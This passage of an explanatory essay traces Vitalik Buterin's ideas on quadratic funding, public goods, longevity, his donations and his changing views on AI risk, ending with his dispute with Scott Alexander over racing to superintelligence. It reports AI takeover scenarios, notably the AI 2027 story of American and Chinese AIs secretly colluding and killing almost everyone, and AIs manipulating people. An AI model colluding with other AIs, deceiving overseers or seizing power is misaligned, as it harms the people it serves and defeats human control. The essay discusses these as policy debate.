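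He proposed several defences. The simplest is to check that each account belongs to a different person, which stops fake accounts but not bribery. Another limits how much any two donors can gain by acting together. The match is really a sum over pairs: each pair of donors adds 2√(c₁c₂), so a hundred people giving $1 form 4,950 pairs and add $2 per pair, or $9,900. Buterin suggested shrinking each pair's share as the two donors' giving overlaps more:

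```
pair's share = 2√(c₁c₂) × M / (M + overlap)
```

Here the overlap is the sum of √(c₁c₂) over every project the pair both support, and M is a number the organisers choose. If M is $10, two people who each give $1 to the same project keep 91% of their normal match. If they each give $1 to the same 90 projects, they keep only 10%. However much they give, they can never draw more than $20 from the fund. This works well against a couple of rich friends, but it does little against a hundred fake accounts that each give $1 once, so organisers still need to check identities.

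His answer to bribery relies on secrecy. Participants send encrypted votes or donations, and they can secretly replace the key that makes their choices count. Someone who takes a bribe can show the briber a vote and then cancel it without the briber being able to tell. An operator adds up the results and publishes a mathematical proof that the sum is right, so no one has to trust it to count honestly. But the operator can still see how people voted, so they have to trust it not to sell that information.

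### From public goods to open source

In *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), Buterin complained that people stretch the phrase "public goods" to cover almost anything. Many take it to mean something a government makes. When he searched Twitter for "building a public good", he soon found commercial projects with their own coins. He had nothing against such projects, but he thought the phrase had come to mean little more than "project". He also linked this loose usage to a common complaint that public goods funding goes to whatever sounds good and to insiders who know how to ask for it.

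"Open source" has had an agreed definition for decades, and anyone can check whether a project meets it. Buterin wanted to add a few tests for blockchain applications, including whether users would be safe if the developers attacked them and whether the application would keep working if the developers left.

Some public goods, such as clean air and national defence, can't themselves be released as open source. Buterin argued that the cheapest way to provide such goods worldwide often involves open research, as with cleaner air. Defence was a harder case. He argued that a military technology you'd be uncomfortable publishing may help your own country but probably doesn't help the world. Food, power and internet systems that sustain people in a crisis are different, because a country can share them without arming anyone.

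The change of wording makes it easier to say which projects qualify. But plenty of open-source software is useless, and Buterin concedes that funders still have to find the valuable projects. They would face the same popularity contests and collusion as before.

### Longevity and Zuzalu

Buterin has cared about ageing for years without writing a blog post about it. In his Twitter profile, as copied by Upcarta, he links to "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and calls it important. In the story, a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and everyone has learned to accept it, just as people accept death from old age. Buterin has also compared the toll of ageing to a Second World War every two years, in a comment on Twitter.

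On his site, Buterin writes about longevity in passages of essays on other subjects. He discusses it alongside other technologies in "Endnotes on 2020", an essay mostly about crypto and economics. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he uses the rise in life expectancy over the past century as evidence of how much technology has done for people, and of how much harm delaying it would do. He also believes that the direction of technology matters and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right one. Longer lives are part of his case for technology in general, which may be why he has never written a separate essay about them.

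Buterin gave longevity more attention in person than in his writing. In spring 2023 he organised Zuzalu, a temporary town in Montenegro where about 200 people lived for two months. He wanted to see what would happen if a conference lasted long enough for people to form habits and friendships. Longevity was one of the main themes, alongside cryptography, AI, public goods and new kinds of communities, and residents heard talks and tried out healthy routines together. Some residents also held an event on existential risk and crypto, which they advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several later gatherings copied Zuzalu's format.

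### Where the money went

Buterin's donations began well before his essays on AI. In December 2017 he gave about $764,000 in ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how advanced AI could cause human extinction. A couple of months later he gave $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation, which works on ageing.

His largest donations came from coins sent to him as a publicity stunt. In the spring of 2021, the makers of several dog-themed coins sent him enormous amounts without asking, hoping to attract buyers. The creator of Shiba Inu (SHIB) sent him half of the total supply. In May, Buterin gave away a fraction of them and destroyed most of the rest, which had a market value of more than $6 billion.

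Those headline values are misleading because they are just the number of coins times the latest price. Few people were buying, so selling a large amount would push the price down. The table therefore gives both the value on the day and roughly what the recipients could get by selling.

| Date | Recipient | Gift | Value at the time | Realised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | MIRI | Ether | $0.76 million | About the same |
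| Feb 2018 | SENS Research Foundation | Ether | $2.4 million | About the same |
| May 2021 | GiveWell | Ether | $54 million | About the same |
| May 2021 | MIRI | Ether | $4.4 million | About the same |
| May 2021 | India's Crypto Relief fund | SHIB and some ether | Over $1 billion | Much less; $190 million went back to Buterin |
| May 2021 | Future of Life Institute | SHIB | About $665 million | About $500 million |
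| May 2021 | Methuselah Foundation (longevity) | Dogelon Mars coins and some ether | Over $300 million | Far less, as few people were buying |
| From 2022 | Balvi | Returned SHIB money and his own funds | About $210 million | About the same |
| 2026 | Open-source security and privacy | 16,384 ether | $45 million | Not yet spent in full |

GiveWell recommends charities that save or improve lives cheaply, mostly in poor countries. Crypto Relief raised money to help India through a severe wave of Covid. Its founder, Sandeep Nailwal, later returned part of Buterin's gift, and Buterin used the money to start Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease. Blockchain.News reported that in October 2025 Buterin said the returned amount was $190 million and that he had recently added about $20 million of his own. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, gave another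 $10 million. The $190 million appears twice in the table, so adding up the rows would overstate Buterin's giving.

The 2026 pledge is for open-source security and privacy, according to *Vitalik Buterin Calls Time On Ethereum Layer 2 Crutch*. It fits his recent writing more closely than his 2021 gifts do, and unlike the dog coins, it came from his own holdings.

The gift to the Future of Life Institute made the biggest difference to AI policy. The institute works on existential risks and used some of the money for the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which support AI safety researchers. Buterin has since written on X that he expected the institute to get at most $10 million to $25 million for the coins, but it got about $500 million.

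He has also distanced himself from how the institute used the money. He wrote that when he gave it, the institute had a plan covering several existential risks, including engineered diseases and nuclear war. It later put much more of its effort into cultural and political campaigns about AI, citing AI's rapid progress and large AI companies' heavy spending on lobbying. Buterin worries that coordinated political action backed by large sums can provoke a backlash or lead to authoritarian, fragile solutions.

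The half-billion-dollar donation is weak evidence that Buterin made AI his main cause in 2021, because he thought he was giving a small fraction of that amount, and the recipient had wider aims. His gifts to MIRI were much smaller, but he knew the value of the currency he gave, and MIRI worked on little except AI.

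## What has he argued about AI, and how have his views changed?

Buterin has argued since 2016 that superintelligence is dangerous, and for most of that time he has worried just as much about who would control it. His proposed remedies have changed more than these concerns. In 2016 he treated AI safety as a problem of writing good rules for clever agents. By 2023 he wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, and in 2025 he also proposed ways to slow AI down. In November 2026 he argued with one of his heroes over whether careful companies should race to build superintelligence first.

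### Rigid rules for clever agents

Buterin published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* on 4 July 2016, less than three weeks after the theft from The DAO and more than a year before his first large gift to AI safety. He argued that blockchain designers and existential-risk researchers work on much the same problem, because both have to write simple, inflexible rules for intelligent agents who may find ways around them.

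A superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might kill everyone, because then no one would have cancer. If its makers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead. The DAO's programmers had made the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, because the thief used their withdrawal function as they had written it.

Buterin described AI safety as people with an IQ of 150 trying to control a machine with an IQ of 6,000, and blockchain design as an attempt to control people with an IQ of 150 using rules with an IQ of 5.

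Formal verification was one technique he thought the fields could share. A programmer can use it to prove a narrow property of a program, such as that a fund always waits at least seven days before paying out, which gives people time to notice a theft and respond. Nobody can prove that a program is "honest" in general, because nobody can write down everything that people value.

The comparison doesn't hold when the rules fail, because Ethereum's users could undo the DAO theft with a fork, but people might not get a second chance with a superintelligence.

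### Speeding up defence

Buterin usually opposes slowing technology down. He wrote *My techno-optimism* a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and markets, much of which he agreed with. He pointed out that even the two world wars are only dips in the long rise of life expectancy, and he thought a decade of delay could do great harm.

He made an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than ours, while earlier inventions were tools. An AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors to rebuild, as there would be after most other disasters, probably including nuclear war. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5% to 10% on average. Buterin's own estimate, or "p(doom)", was about 10% in 2023 and 2024.

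He was also afraid of what people would do with AI. For most of history no ruler could watch everyone, but AI can read every message and check every camera, so distance from rulers protects people much less. Buterin asked his followers on three social platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose the delay for each of the three monopolists he named. The result surprised him, even though his followers probably distrust central power more than most people do.

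His answer was d/acc, which puts defence and decentralisation first. Buterin's models were Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia whose people lived for centuries beyond the reach of nearby states. Mountains protected both without giving anyone inside them much power over the rest. He divided defence into four kinds:

| Kind of defence | Example |
|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Local food, power and internet supplies that keep working when supply chains break |
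| Biological | Air filters that remove viruses from indoor air |
| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they are over 18, for instance, without revealing who they are |
| Information | Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a correction to a post only if readers who usually disagree both find it helpful |

Air filters are a good example of what he wants because they work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. If each sick person infects three others and clean air prevents three quarters of those infections, each case leads to only 0.75 new ones and the outbreak dies out.

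Buterin was warier of weapons, even defensive ones. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours on its podcast that someone might start building them because of the war in Ukraine, then see a completely different war in Gaza a year later.

Buterin thinks the order in which technologies advance matters, while supporters of e/acc want all technology to advance as fast as possible. In 2023 he sympathised with the fears of campaigners for a pause, who want governments to stop labs from training more powerful models. But he wrote mostly about what to build, and he worried about how much power someone would need to enforce a pause.

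#### Can defence keep up?

Attackers may have the easier job, because someone who designs a virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to fit filters in millions of buildings. Buterin replies that people can start on broad protections years in advance, because these don't depend on guessing the attack.

This works best when no one is far ahead. In his 80,000 Hours interview in 2024, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplied someone's computing power by a hundred. Defences would have no time to spread, because whoever made the discovery could use it to find the other breakthroughs before anyone else, and "then they take over everything".

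Even without such a leap, filters and encryption might not contain a machine far cleverer than the people who installed them. Buterin addressed superintelligence separately in the 2023 essay. He favoured people merging with AI gradually, through tools that keep a human involved at every step and eventually through devices that connect to the brain. This is the most speculative part of his programme, because AI might become superintelligent well before anyone has a brain implant that could keep up.

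### Adding brakes

Buterin returned to this weakness in "d/acc: one year later", a January 2025 essay that ChainCatcher published in English as *Vitalik's new article* (2025). He reported progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air and Community Notes. But he acknowledged, as CryptoRank reported, that in the first essay he had told people which good technologies to build without giving them a strategy for stopping bad ones. Critics thought advanced AI would need regulation. Buterin replied that some regulation fits d/acc well and proposed two measures.

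The first was legal liability. Courts could hold the people who use an AI, the companies that offer it as a service or the developers who build it responsible for harm. Buterin leaned towards holding users liable, because they decide what the AI does and because heavy liability for developers could discourage them from releasing open models. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does serious damage with it. A company that runs a power station would then have a strong reason to make it hard to hack, so the rule would encourage defence without anyone having to plan it.

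Liability would do little to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. If liability wasn't enough, Buterin had a stronger measure in mind, which ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) describes as a "soft pause" on industrial computer hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%. He imagined it lasting a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

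If computing power were doubling every year, a 90% cut would set the world back a little over three years and a 99% cut between six and seven.

He sketched a scheme in which each industrial AI chip would include a small component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies could stop all the chips but not just one country's. Consumer devices would not have the component.

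The design is clever because it limits the people who hold the switch as well as the labs. But it would require the few companies that make advanced chips to install the component and governments to agree on the signatories, and a country that made its own chips could leave the component out. Buterin had moved a long way from 2023, when he mostly wanted to speed things up.

### The reply to *AI 2027*

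Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including the essayist Scott Alexander, released *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In the darker ending, American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal. In 2030 the AI in charge spreads engineered diseases through the world's cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing almost everyone.

Buterin expected AI to take longer than AI 2027 predicted, but in his July 2025 reply he accepted its timetable for the sake of argument. He objected that only the attacker gets much stronger in the scenario. If one AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, other AIs should be able to fit buildings with filters, virus detectors and ultraviolet lamps by then. Programmers could use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. People could also have their own AI to warn them when another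 AI is trying to manipulate them.

He concluded that if a well-prepared world can survive contact with a stronger AI, it matters less which country or company builds one first, and there is less reason to help a favourite win. He still thought slowing AI development was a good idea.

*AI 2027* itself contains a strong objection to Buterin's argument. By the time of the attack, the AI that might have defended people has joined the attacking side, and filters offer little protection if the AI that installed them is trying to kill everyone. His argument therefore holds only if people have capable AIs that don't depend on the leading labs.

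He had argued for such AIs since at least May 2024. In a statement that CryptoSlate reported, he called superintelligent AI "very risky", opposed rushing into it and described open models running on ordinary hardware as a hedge against a future in which a few servers mediate most human thought. He also supported stricter rules for "large" models than for "small" ones. He noted that a model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, was too big for consumer machines.

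In an April 2026 post, he described a private AI setup that applies d/acc at the scale of one person. He runs open-weight models on his own computer so that his questions don't go to a company, and he limits what the models can do because an attacker might trick them. This setup protects privacy well but would do less against a hostile superintelligence, because a model that fits on a personal computer is weaker than the ones the big labs run.

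### The argument with Scott Alexander

Buterin's tone was more urgent by November 2026. He opens *Contra Scott on SURA*, dated 28 November, by observing that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. He sides with neither the people who expect another industrial revolution nor those who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years. He claims only "medium confidence" and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

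Buterin was answering "Against SURA", a post by Alexander. Since his teens, Buterin has counted Alexander among his top five heroes. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Buterin describes it as advice to people at a leading AI company who think it is recklessly building something that could end the world. The advice is to leave at once, then explain why to the media and governments.

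Alexander was attacking a broader position, SURA, which he defines as the view that companies, their employees and even countries must stop whether or not their rivals do (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

#### Alexander's case for plan C

Alexander's first choice is plan A, a pause that everyone agrees to. He doesn't expect it to happen, so he wants people to prepare for plan C as well. In Buterin's summary, plan C goes like this:

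1. The companies that care most about alignment, which means making an AI act on human values, race ahead and widen their lead.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

If careful people resign or careful companies stop, reckless ones will be ahead when the dangerous moment comes. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, supports stopping and disputes much of Alexander's post. But he agrees that plan A is uncertain and that many good futures involve plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point.

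#### What if everyone did it?

Buterin's objection comes from Alexander's own early writing. Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for good people. Logical debate is asymmetric because it is easier to argue well for something true. Buterin took from these essays a rule he still follows, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

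Plan C fails this test because only one side can have a lead. If five labs each believe they are the careful one, each has to outrun the other four and will see their progress as a threat. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects this pressure to produce secrecy and an ever narrower idea of who can be trusted. He also doubts that the winner could align its AI or keep control of it in such a hurry.

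Buterin thinks people in San Francisco's AI circles have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. They used to ask what would be good for everyone, and now they ask which group should win. He compares plan C to an openly nationalistic post by an American entrepreneur and says the two plans are nearly the same, despite plan C's gentler tone. This is unfair to Alexander in one respect, since he would much rather have a pause that includes the rivals.

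Alexander made that point in his reply, part of which Pace (2026) reproduces in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but didn't see why the better side should then surrender. He said he votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and that he wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

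Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, answered with cases where the better side's weapon threatens everyone. In one, Badistan is building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and Thirdistan races to do the same so it can seize power first. Pace asks whether a third country that stops Badistan should then reward Thirdistan.

The two men disagree about whether winning the AI race is safe. A country that wins a defensive war is usually safer afterwards, but a careful lab that wins the race may still lose control of the AI it built. The lab's good intentions matter less the more likely that seems.

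Buterin's test shows that plan C can't be a rule for everyone, but it doesn't settle what a careful lab should do about a reckless rival that refuses to stop. Irving (2026) offers a partial answer in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A lab could pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. It would lose only some of its lead, and its rivals would have evidence that it was serious. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this kind of pause.

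### Open weights and shared control

Buterin's distrust of a closed race also explains his sympathy for labs, in China and elsewhere, that let anyone download their models. American critics call some of these labs "distillation attackers" (distillation means training one model on another's answers). Buterin has trouble taking the insult seriously. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open weights reduce the closed labs' advantage and give more people the tools to defend themselves. He also points out that the closed labs' plans for sharing their wealth focus on their own countries, so most people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

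But open weights also help attackers, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Five days after Buterin's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will make discoveries nobody planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Such a lead gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities. That week, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new cryptography after recent advances.

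This is a serious problem for d/acc because it means a temporary monopoly can sometimes help defence. Buterin answers by comparing the risks. In 2024 he judged an open ecosystem less likely to end in catastrophe than corporate or military control of AI. He may be right about lasting control, but this doesn't answer the case for a few months' head start on a particular discovery.

His alternative to plan C combines open models with widely shared defensive tools, cryptographic checks and oversight by more than one country. The last part of the SURA essay considers what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence is coming and more worried about open weights. One idea is a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically between jurisdictions so that no single organisation held the full set. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could use the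 most powerful machines, as with the signatures in his soft pause.

He treats SURA as one option among several for people who already work at the labs. They can resign and speak out, move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field quietly.
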